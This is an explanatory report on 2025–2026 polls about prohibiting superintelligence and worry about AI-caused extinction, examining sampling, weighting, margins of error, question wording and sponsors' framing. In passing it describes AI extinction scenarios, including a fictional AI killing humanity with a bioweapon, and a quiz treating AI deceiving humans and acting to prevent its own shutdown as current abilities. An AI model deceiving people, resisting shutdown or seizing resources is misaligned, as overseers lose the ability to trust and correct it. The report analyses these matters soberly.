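# Polling on a superintelligence ban and on AI extinction risk in 2025

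## What was asked in 2025, by whom, and how such surveys work

In 2025, research institutes, a university, commercial pollsters and a campaigning nonprofit surveyed the public about AI that might surpass humans. Some organisations asked whether its development should be stopped or delayed, and others asked whether people worried that AI would cause human extinction. Most of the surveys took place in the United States, and their wording varied considerably. Three prominent public warnings about such AI also appeared that year: an online scenario in April, a book in September and an open statement in October.

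### Superintelligence, prohibition and extinction

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It did not exist in 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs…* that there was no consensus on whether or when it would arrive.

Pollsters describe AI to respondents in different ways. The firm Bryson Gillette polled Americans for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before answering questions about it. The description included systems that redesign themselves and "outmaneuver human organizations" in business or war. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2024) described AI much more modestly, as "designed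 to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Respondents to the two surveys were therefore judging different things, though both surveys asked about AI.

A prohibition on superintelligence would forbid anyone to develop it, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. Its advocates in 2025 did not want to end all AI. In its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute favoured controllable AI tools for problems in health, energy and education.

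AI extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills every human being. Engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from the result what goals the training has produced. The usual argument is that a system far more capable than people, with goals nobody chose, might take the resources people need to live, and that people could no more outwit it than beat a strong chess program. Critics reply that nobody has made a scientific case for this. Surveys measure how many people worry about the outcome or expect it, but they cannot settle the dispute.

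Worry about human extinction is distinct from more general unease about jobs, fakes or dependence on machines. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 5–7 March, the commercial polling company YouGov asked about fifteen harms, from deepfakes to damaged mental health, and then asked a separate question about "the end of the human race on Earth".

### Who answers

A pollster questions at most a few thousand people and infers from them what a whole population thinks, so the accuracy of a poll depends heavily on how it finds them. Pew Research Center, a research institute in Washington, uses a probability panel, which is a standing pool of respondents recruited by random selection. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes how Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, sends each a letter and an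 incentive, and invites the adult whose birthday comes next. People who join take surveys online or by telephone. Nearly every adult has some chance of getting the letter, and Pew can account for that chance when it calculates its results.

Refusals weaken the design. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 91% of the panellists approached answered, but the response rate falls to 3% when the count includes everyone who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later dropped out.

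An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys. YouGov uses one and can question about 1,100 members in three or four days. No one knows how likely a given American was to join, so YouGov has to choose which members to survey and then weight their answers to make the sample resemble the country.

Weighting means counting some answers more than others. If young men make up half as large a share of the sample as of the population, each young man's answers count double. YouGov weights by gender, age, race, education, past votes, party and voter registration. In March its weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.062, with an average of one, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted more than a hundred times as much as the least heavily weighted. Pew also weights its sample. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses. If people who volunteer for online surveys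 are more at ease with computers than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting won't remove that difference, which could affect the results on AI questions.

Bryson Gillette reached its 2,000 respondents online, through text messages and a panel, and describes them all as "randomly selected". This does not necessarily mean they were a random sample of the public, because people drawn at random from a pool of volunteers are still volunteers.

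### What chance can do to a result

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result. YouGov published enough detail about its March survey to work one out. For an answer near 50%, at the customary 95% level of confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n),

where n is the number of respondents. With 1,132 of them it comes to 2.9 points. Unequal weights then make the sample less informative than its size suggests, since a few people carry much of the result. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov gives s as 0.921, which makes the factor 1.36 and the margin 4.0 points, the same ±4% that the company prints. For answers far from 50% the margin is smaller: about 2.8 points for an answer that 15% of people give.

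A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey alone, because both contain chance error and one result may be too low while the other is too high. When the errors are independent, the margin on the change is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. YouGov (2025) put the margin of its late-June survey at about 4 points as well, so the margin on a change from March to June is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A rise of 5 points between those surveys could be due to chance, even though it exceeds the margin printed on each.

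Bryson Gillette reports a margin of ±2.2 points, which the same formula gives for 2,000 respondents with no correction for weighting. But the firm did weight its sample, so the reported margin may be too small. If its weights varied as much as YouGov's, the margin would be about 3 points.

These margin-of-error calculations assume random selection. For an opt-in panel, they hold only to the extent that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample. The margin also doesn't cover errors unrelated to sampling, and Pew warns that question wording can bias a poll.

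### What the question can do to a result

Some people will agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it inflates support for any proposal worded as a statement to agree with. Pew avoided it in 2024 by offering two opposite worries, that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and by rotating their order.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 14–16 August, used a pick-list question, in which people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from eleven options, ranging from nuclear war to an alien invasion. A person who fears AI but fears three other things more would not be counted in the AI figure, but would count as concerned in the March survey, where YouGov asked about AI by itself.

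Pick-lists come closer to measuring salience, how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is not front of mind for the general public. Pew therefore keeps technical terms out of its questions and often offers "not sure" as an answer, which around a fifth of respondents choose on some questions. Without that option, some of these people would choose a side.

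Researchers can measure the effect of wording with a split-sample test, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, any difference in answers beyond the margin of error comes from the wording. To follow opinion over time, they need a tracker, which repeats a question in the same words. YouGov labels its extinction list as a tracking question and repeated it unchanged in its autumn survey, *The Rapture*.

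Readers can check most of this in a topline, a document that gives a pollster's exact questions and the overall percentages. YouGov's toplines also give the field dates, the weighting variables and the number of questions left out, which was 103 in March. The omission matters a little because earlier questions can affect later answers. Even the published questions show that YouGov asked people about the fifteen harms before it asked them about the end of the human race.

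### Who pays

A poll's sponsor can usually shape the questions, the text that respondents read beforehand and the timing of the release. This is a reason to read the wording closely, though it does not make the answers false. The Future of Life Institute released its poll to accompany a call for prohibition. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI which said that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics "warn of extreme risks", which is balanced enough. They also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, a sentence that a sponsor with no stake might have left out. The institute encouraged independent researchers to run more such studies in its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

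Pew's funding comes mainly from its parent organization, The Pew Charitable Trusts (Pew Research Center, 2025). YouGov names no outside client for its AI surveys.

### The campaigns and surveys of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, was the year's first widely noticed warning. It tells the story of a fictional American company that automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the race continues and the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down and a small committee ends up in command of an obedient superintelligence. Calling the scenario campaigning would be a stretch, since the team wrote on its website that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming at accurate prediction, though they did hope to start a broad public conversation.

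Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and that all countries must halt large-scale development of general AI. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and reviewers were divided.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. (Its website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, but Nolan covered the launch on 22 October.) The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph, which Zvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists human extinction among the concerns, after lost livelihoods, lost freedoms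 and threats to national security.

The signatories described their demand differently. In the press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote in the same release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A poll question can follow either reading, and the two are not equally demanding. Polls are also evidence of whether the Statement's condition about public buy-in has been met, although the Statement sets no level of support that would count as strong.

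Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatories at the launch, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and figures as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Tens of thousands had signed by the end of the year. Axios also noted that the institute had called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 in a 2023 letter, which had little effect.

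Pew surveyed its panel in March about regulation, for an analysis of party differences (Pew Research Center, 2025), and in June for a September report on AI's impact on people and society (Pew Research Center, 2025). YouGov asked about AI's effects on society in *AI Uses* (2025) and again in early August in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered daily life, education, medicine and jobs. The news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos ran a survey in August, which Mr. Branding's blog post *Poll* (2025) describes.

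| Field dates | Organisation | Sponsor | Sample | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 August 2024 | Pew Research Center | Pew Charitable Trusts | 5,410 US adults, probability panel | AI's effects over 20 years; regulation |
| 5–7 March 2025 | YouGov | None named | 1,132 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | Particular harms; end of the human race |
| 24–30 March | Pew Research Center | Pew Charitable Trusts | 3,605 US adults, probability panel | Regulating AI |
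| **3 April** | ***AI 2027* appears** | | | |
| Released 16 April | Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Daily life, education, medicine, jobs |
| 23–25 April | YouGov | None named | 1,100 US adult citizens | Effects on society |
| 9–15 June | Pew Research Center | Pew Charitable Trusts | 5,023 US adults, probability panel | Impact on people and society |
| 27–30 June | YouGov | None named | 1,112 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | End of the human race; society; jobs |
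| 8–11 August | YouGov | None named | 1,122 US adult citizens | Effects on society |
| 13–18 August | Reuters/Ipsos | Reuters | 4,446 US adults, online | Politics, jobs, natural resources |
| 14–16 August | YouGov | None named | 1,128 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | Causes of extinction; benefits and drawbacks |
| **16 September** | ***If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears** | | | |
| 29 September–5 October | Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, text message and panel | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI |
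| **22 October** | **Statement on Superintelligence** | | | |

The dates limit what each survey can show about the campaigns. YouGov asked about the end of the human race in March, before *AI 2027* came out, and again in June, after *AI 2027* but before the book. Bryson Gillette finished interviewing 17 days before the Statement, so the Statement could not have affected its results.

Pew published its report on 3 April 2025, the same day as *AI 2027*, but had interviewed the public between 12 and 18 August 2024. The figures therefore describe opinion more than seven months before publication and before any of the 2025 campaigns. The closest Pew came to measuring worry about extinction was to ask how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years.

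## Advocacy groups' polls on banning or delaying superintelligence

Pew's question about "major harm" did not mention superintelligence. Most of the organisations that did ask about superintelligence wanted governments to restrict it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the most detailed of their 2025 polls. Its headline result was that 64% of American adults oppose developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone shows that it is safe.

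### What respondents read and rated

Judging by the order of its slides, Bryson Gillette first asked its 2,000 respondents what they knew about AI, how often they used it and how much its long-term effects concerned them. It also quizzed them on what AI could already do. Respondents then read about two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI would match skilled professionals at a wide range of work, such as treating patients, drafting contracts or carrying out a business plan over several years. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI had announced that they intended to build superhuman AI.

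This is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, so the firm asked about the right thing. But many respondents probably formed their opinion of it during the interview, so the order of the questions matters. Before giving an overall position, respondents seem to have rated six benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to, on a scale from a "very good" reason to a "very bad" one.

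| Superhuman AI: reason to develop | Good reason | Reason not to develop | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
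| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transforming human society and values | 61% |

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still call it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, as 66% of respondents did. That figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to kill everyone, or even worry that it will. The Future of Life Institute listed extinction among the top reasons, but respondents hardly distinguished between the six risks, which all scored within five points of one another. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason. Some of them may have meant only that extinction would be bad, because the scale required people to call it a "good" reason in order to object to it.

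Respondents also did not have to weigh one side against the other in their ratings. Since 67% accepted scientific progress as a good reason to go ahead and 66% accepted extinction as a good reason not to, at least 33% must have accepted both.

### The 64% and the 5%

The overall question did ask for a decision. Bryson Gillette grouped the answers into people who were "not bought in" to development under current conditions, people who were "ambiguous" and people who were "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two answers that make up the 64%: 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that superhuman AI can be controlled and made safe. (Transformer, a publication about AI, disclosed that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher.)

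| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The shares for normal business processes come from subtracting the 5% from the "bought in" totals of 17% and 16%, so they could be off by a percentage point because of rounding. About 4% of respondents fall outside all the groups. The firm's executive summary gives the "bought in" share for expert-level AI as just under one in ten, but its tables give 17%.

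Adding the 30% to the 34% is a reasonable way to count people who oppose going ahead now, but a less reasonable way to measure support for a ban. The question was about how the technology should be developed, and it didn't mention a law or specify who would confirm that the technology was safe. Someone who trusted a company's own safety tests could have chosen the conditional answer. Only the 30% opposed development regardless of what safety tests showed.

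The institute's press release made the result sound closer to its own demand. In it, Hardin wrote that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement" that it is safe and controllable. That figure combines the 34% who wanted confirmation of safety and control, an option that didn't mention agreement among scientists, with the 30% who rejected the technology outright. Scientific consensus is instead one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

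In the same release Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who were ambiguous or unsure and the 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. It is fair to distinguish ordinary commercial development from a race, but the institute also described the 5% as the only supporters of the "status quo" of fast, unregulated development, and many people would call normal business the status quo. In the poll, 64% opposed development under current conditions, 16% favoured it and a fifth did neither, so opposition was clear but not nearly unanimous.

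Another question in the same poll makes the 95% harder to defend. Bryson Gillette asked respondents about several approaches to AI development, one at a time. Among people with low scores on its AI quiz, 39% supported "unrestricted development". This group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to about 6% of all adults, more than the 5% reported as wanting a fast and unregulated approach. Support was 46% among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI and 52% among those who worked in AI, so the national figure must be higher than 6%.

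### Supporting several policies at once

On that list of approaches, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. Support was about as high for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe drew 64%, a separate result from the headline 64%. Regulating AI like software ranked third overall, ahead of the pause, so its support was between 64% and 73%.

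These approaches are hard to combine. American regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, whereas companies can release most software without approval. A pause would stop the work that the other approaches would regulate. Yet at least 37% of respondents must have supported both heavy regulation and an immediate pause, and at least 28% must have supported both a pause and software-style regulation.

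Some of this is probably acquiescence, since respondents were asked to support or oppose each approach separately. Some of it is reasonable, because a person who wants more control over AI may welcome any measure that seems to provide it and leave the choice of measure to others. Either way, 64% would accept a pause, but the share who would choose one over strict regulation could be much smaller. Bryson Gillette did not ask respondents to choose between the two. The institute nevertheless summarised the poll as showing a preference for pharmaceutical-style oversight over industry "self-regulation", without mentioning that software-style regulation was also popular.

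The order of preference varied somewhat between groups. Men, people in households earning over $100,000, technology workers and daily AI users ranked software-style regulation first. The pause came second among people in households earning under $50,000, people who had never used AI tools and people with low quiz scores.

The institute also reported that two-thirds of adults saw at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed "without proper safeguards". That condition, which opens the question, accounts for much of this result, because calling safeguards "proper" suggests that leaving them out would do harm.

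### The AI knowledge score

The quiz had sixteen items, and Bryson Gillette divided respondents into high scorers (12 to 16 right), moderate scorers (8 to 11) and low scorers (7 or fewer). High scorers were much more opposed to superhuman AI.

| | High score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Not bought in to superhuman AI | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Bought in to superhuman AI | 13% | 15% | 23% |
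| Extinction is a good reason not to develop | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Loss of control is a good reason not to develop | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Solving scientific challenges is a good reason to develop | 69% | 67% | 59% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is much too large to be due to chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the margin of error on the difference is around 7 points, or perhaps 9 after correcting for weighting like YouGov's.

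The quiz results can't establish that people grow more worried as they learn about AI, although the institute wrote that people with more knowledge "demand tighter safeguards". Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as the correct answer to the questions of whether AI could already deceive humans and whether it could already act to prevent its own shutdown. AI safety researchers have evidence for those answers, but anyone who believes them has a reason to oppose a more powerful version, so the score partly measures the opinion it is meant to explain.

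Age also makes the results harder to interpret, because people aged 55 and over made up 47% of the high scorers and opponents of superhuman AI also tended to be older. Low scorers gave lower ratings to the risks and to most of the benefits, which suggests that some were unsure or had little interest in the subject.

Self-described knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Of the people bought in to superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. Of those not bought in, 55% claimed only basic knowledge or none. Whether informed people are more opposed to superhuman AI therefore depends on whether "informed" means scoring well on this quiz or rating one's own knowledge highly.

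### Was it the first such survey?

The institute said its poll was, to its knowledge, "the first public large-scale survey" specifically about American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll was unusually detailed, but it was not the first on the subject. Zhang (2019) reported that Americans gave mixed support to developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant tasks, and expected it to do more harm than good. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked about banning AGI smarter than humans. Its *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023) put support at 63%, nearly the same as the Future of Life Institute's headline figure two years later.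 Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, has a category for support for a ban on superintelligence, with five questions and 62.8% agreement.

A third early poll, from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation, also found 63% support. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023) describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters on 2–6 September 2023. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 16% disagreed with the goal and 21% didn't know, but describes that goal in one place as "delaying" superintelligence and in another as actively preventing it. The difference matters a lot to anyone citing the 63% as support for a ban. AI Impacts recorded that the institute and YouGov also found, in the same period, that 62% agreed it would be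 good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 26% disagreed. These 2023 results cannot show what people thought in 2025.

### A ban against its alternatives

In a January 2025 poll for Transformer, the AI Policy Institute asked about a ban again, this time having respondents choose between policies shown two at a time. Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) lists three policies. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems larger than any in existence, until research proved that more powerful ones would be safe. Safety mandates would require companies to meet safety and security standards, and to release an advanced model only after a government board certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. With no regulation, the law would hold users responsible for illegal acts and place no new duties on the companies that make the models.

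The institute repeated the exercise, with some changes, on 10–11 June 2026 for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In both years, mandatory safety rules drew more support than a ban, and a ban drew more support than no regulation.

| Choice offered | January 2025: 1,228 respondents | June 2026: 1,007 likely voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% ban, 18% no regulation, 34% not sure | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure |
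| Ban or mandatory safety rules | 20% ban, 58% rules, 22% not sure | 21% ban, 66% rules, 13% not sure |
| Mandatory safety rules or no regulation | 73% rules, 7% no regulation, 20% not sure | 78% rules, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |

Support for the same ban fell when the alternative was mandatory rules instead of no regulation, from 48% to 20% in January 2025 and from 63% to 21% in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute reasonably called its 63% "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". In June 2026, support for banning a local data centre similarly fell from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative included safety standards and job protections.

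Press coverage of the January poll led with the weaker comparison. The subheading of Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* says that the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. The article also says that people would sooner "halt AI development entirely", although the ban covered only systems larger than existing ones and would end once research showed they were safe. It reports the 73% for safety mandates but omits the choice in which the ban lost 58% to 20%.

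The 20% doesn't measure support for banning superintelligence, either, because the proposed ban would have stopped even ordinary chatbot improvements. A person could reject it and still want superintelligence forbidden. The competing policy also sounded attractive. In 2026 it promised guardrails that would prevent AI from "evading human control", and anyone who believed that promise had little reason to want a ban. Advocates of prohibition argue that nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence, but respondents did not hear that objection.

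In the same June 2026 survey, 82% of voters agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they could demonstrate control over it. The preceding item stated that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. By comparison, 21% of the same voters supported a ban on systems more powerful than today's. The question about smarter-than-human AI covered less technology, offered no rival policy and invited agreement. All three features probably raised support, but their effects can't be separated using this survey.

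The January and June polls are poorly suited to measuring change over time. The January poll described its sample as "respondents", while the June poll sampled likely voters. The June poll also replaced "larger" with "more powerful" in the description of the ban and dropped certification by a government board from the safety rules.

### Britain and Europe

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults on 16–17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 60% support for banning AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% for banning AI that could improve itself recursively and 75% for banning AI that could break out of its environment. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems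 safe before release.

ControlAI's summary gives the percentages in support but not the questions or the percentages opposed, so it isn't clear how many of the other 40% rejected a ban on smarter-than-human AI and how many had no opinion. It also reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". This might mean stopping development or only slowing it, and the 13-point gap between that result and the 60% who supported a ban suggests that many people took it to mean slowing. As in the American polls, requiring proof of safety was more popular than forbidding the technology.

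The poll accompanied a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligence "until we know how to prove that they're safe". His condition is at least as close to the 87% question as to the 60% one.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with responsible AI, ran a much larger survey to find the five groups closest to civic action on AI. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced on 17 July that the foundation had surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment* lists the countries as the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation emphasised personal harms, such as damage to relationships. The Digital Speaker reports that 67%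 of parents felt uneasy about AI romance but only 15% would intervene. Such results are useful for choosing a campaign's audience, but they do not measure support for prohibition.

Seismic's staff doubt that extinction is a good subject for campaigns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. So not every sponsor of AI polls has an interest in finding widespread fear of extinction. Seismic's argument would be better supported by a finding that people worry about AI for personal reasons.

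### The Statement's wording in a 2026 poll

No poll published at the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence tested its demand, but one did four months later. *AI Principles* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19–20 February 2026. The toplines appeared on a campaign website with no sponsor listed. One item repeated the Statement's prohibition and its two conditions almost word for word, with "strong public support" in place of "strong public buy-in". Of those surveyed, 45% strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed, for a total of 69%. Another 24% were not sure, and about 9% disagreed.

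Respondents had considerable preparation before they reached the superintelligence item. They had already chosen one statement from each of six pairs. In one pair, the first statement said that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch, while the second said that it should run with more independence "because speed and scale matter". Between 69% and 80% of respondents chose the first statement in each pair. They then rated a series of principles, with the superintelligence item third, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge".

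Voters rated 34 principles, all favouring limits on AI or duties for its makers, and between 66% and 85% agreed with each one. The prohibition on superintelligence was near the bottom of that range, at 69%. Under the same heading, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly. Since about two-thirds of the sample agreed with whatever principle they saw, the 69% is weak evidence of their views on superintelligence in particular.

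The survey also showed voters pairs of principles and asked which one they supported more. The published percentages average 50, so they appear to be the share of matchups each principle won. Human control of AI came first with 70%, followed by protecting children from emotional exploitation with 69%. The prohibition won 43% and tied for 25th out of 33, which suggests that voters who agreed with it usually supported other principles more.

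### A poll of Live Science readers

On 5 September 2025 the website Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46% of 1,787 respondents wanted to stop AI development immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

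These figures do not measure public opinion. Live Science's respondents, unlike the members of an opt-in panel, came across this one question on a science website and chose to answer it, presumably because they cared about the answer. If only 30% of the site's readers wanted to stop AI, but each of them was twice as likely to vote as any other reader, the result would be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, which is what Live Science got. Thousands more votes would not correct that imbalance. No margin of error applies, and even a complete count of the site's readers would not show what the country thinks.

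### The case against sponsored polls, and the reply

The sponsored polls are much better than that, but their purpose is a problem. On its page for an earlier poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the AI Policy Institute describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI". It intends to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to use polling to build relationships with them. An organisation with that mission has decided what its polls should show before it runs them.

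ControlAI asked about AI that could "break out", which makes the technology sound threatening. *AI Principles* and the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey put worrying items before the policy question. The Future of Life Institute could have used 30%, 64% or 95% as its headline figure. Some of the reporting was also careless. The AI Policy Institute wrote that its earlier poll forced voters to choose between approaches, with 80% for mandatory safety measures and 24% for self-regulation. Those figures add up to 104%, so they cannot be answers to a single forced choice.

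Sponsors can reasonably reply that hardly anyone has a ready opinion about superintelligence, so a pollster has to define it, and any honest definition will include abilities that some people find alarming. The Future of Life Institute gave respondents as many benefits as risks to consider. It also pointed to Quinnipiac, Pew and YouGov surveys that found similar unease about AI. Pollsters without a campaign were interested in the subject too, including Gallup, which asked about the trade-off between safety rules and speed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the institute had asked humanity whether AI companies' plans were acceptable, which the companies had never done.

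The AI Policy Institute published results unhelpful to anyone seeking a ban, along with its full questions, which let readers check how it describes its polling. The institute wrote in its 2026 report that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". *AI Toplines* (2026) gives arguments from both sides in its questions on government testing and export controls, but its three questions comparing a ban, guardrails and no regulation only describe the policies.

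The sponsors' best evidence is that their results agree. The Sentience Institute and the AI Policy Institute both reported 63% support in 2023, ControlAI reported 60% in Britain, the Future of Life Institute 64% and *AI Principles* 69%, despite different samples and definitions. Such agreement would be unlikely if people had answered at random. But none of these results came from asking people to choose between prohibition and strict regulation, so they can't show that people prefer prohibition. In the two AI Policy Institute polls that did offer that choice, only about a fifth chose the ban, though it covered more than superintelligence.

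## Independent polls on slowing and regulating AI

Pollsters with no campaign to promote also asked about AI in 2025 and 2026. They asked mostly about how fast it was developing and who should control it, and they found large majorities in favour of caution and more rules. Advocates of prohibition sometimes treat these results as support for the findings of their own polls. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for an immediate pause, then cites a Quinnipiac result on regulation, which it calls "related". But a person can want slower progress or stricter rules without wanting a ban.

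### Safety rules against speed

Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. Gallup asked respondents whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

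People chose the rules while aware of foreign competition. In the same survey, 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults must therefore have wanted both an American lead and rules that might slow the country down. Only 12% said the United States was moving ahead, while 22% said it was falling behind. The result is more credible because Gallup's partner had no obvious interest in it.

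However, the question's wording probably raised the 80% figure in two ways. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds like less of an imposition than introducing them, although Congress had passed no general AI safety law to maintain. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about leaked medical records had a reason to choose the rules. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind.

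In Gallup's poll, 54% thought the government should make rules for AI companies, 53% thought companies should agree on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. Asked who should test AI before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. Respondents could apparently pick more than one answer. Bryson Gillette's question about superhuman AI did not specify who would confirm that it was safe, but if people feel about superhuman AI as they do about AI in general, most would not accept the developer's word.

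Two other pollsters asked about similar trade-offs. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in the Axios Harris 100, a survey about large companies, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to some mistakes. In December, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that managed the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, a share similar to the Axios Harris result even though the question mentioned China.

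The three results are similar, but few people will say they oppose being careful or getting things right. None of the pollsters specified how much slower development would be or what people would have to give up, so the results are better evidence of whether the public favors slower development than of how much delay it would accept.

### Whether government is doing enough

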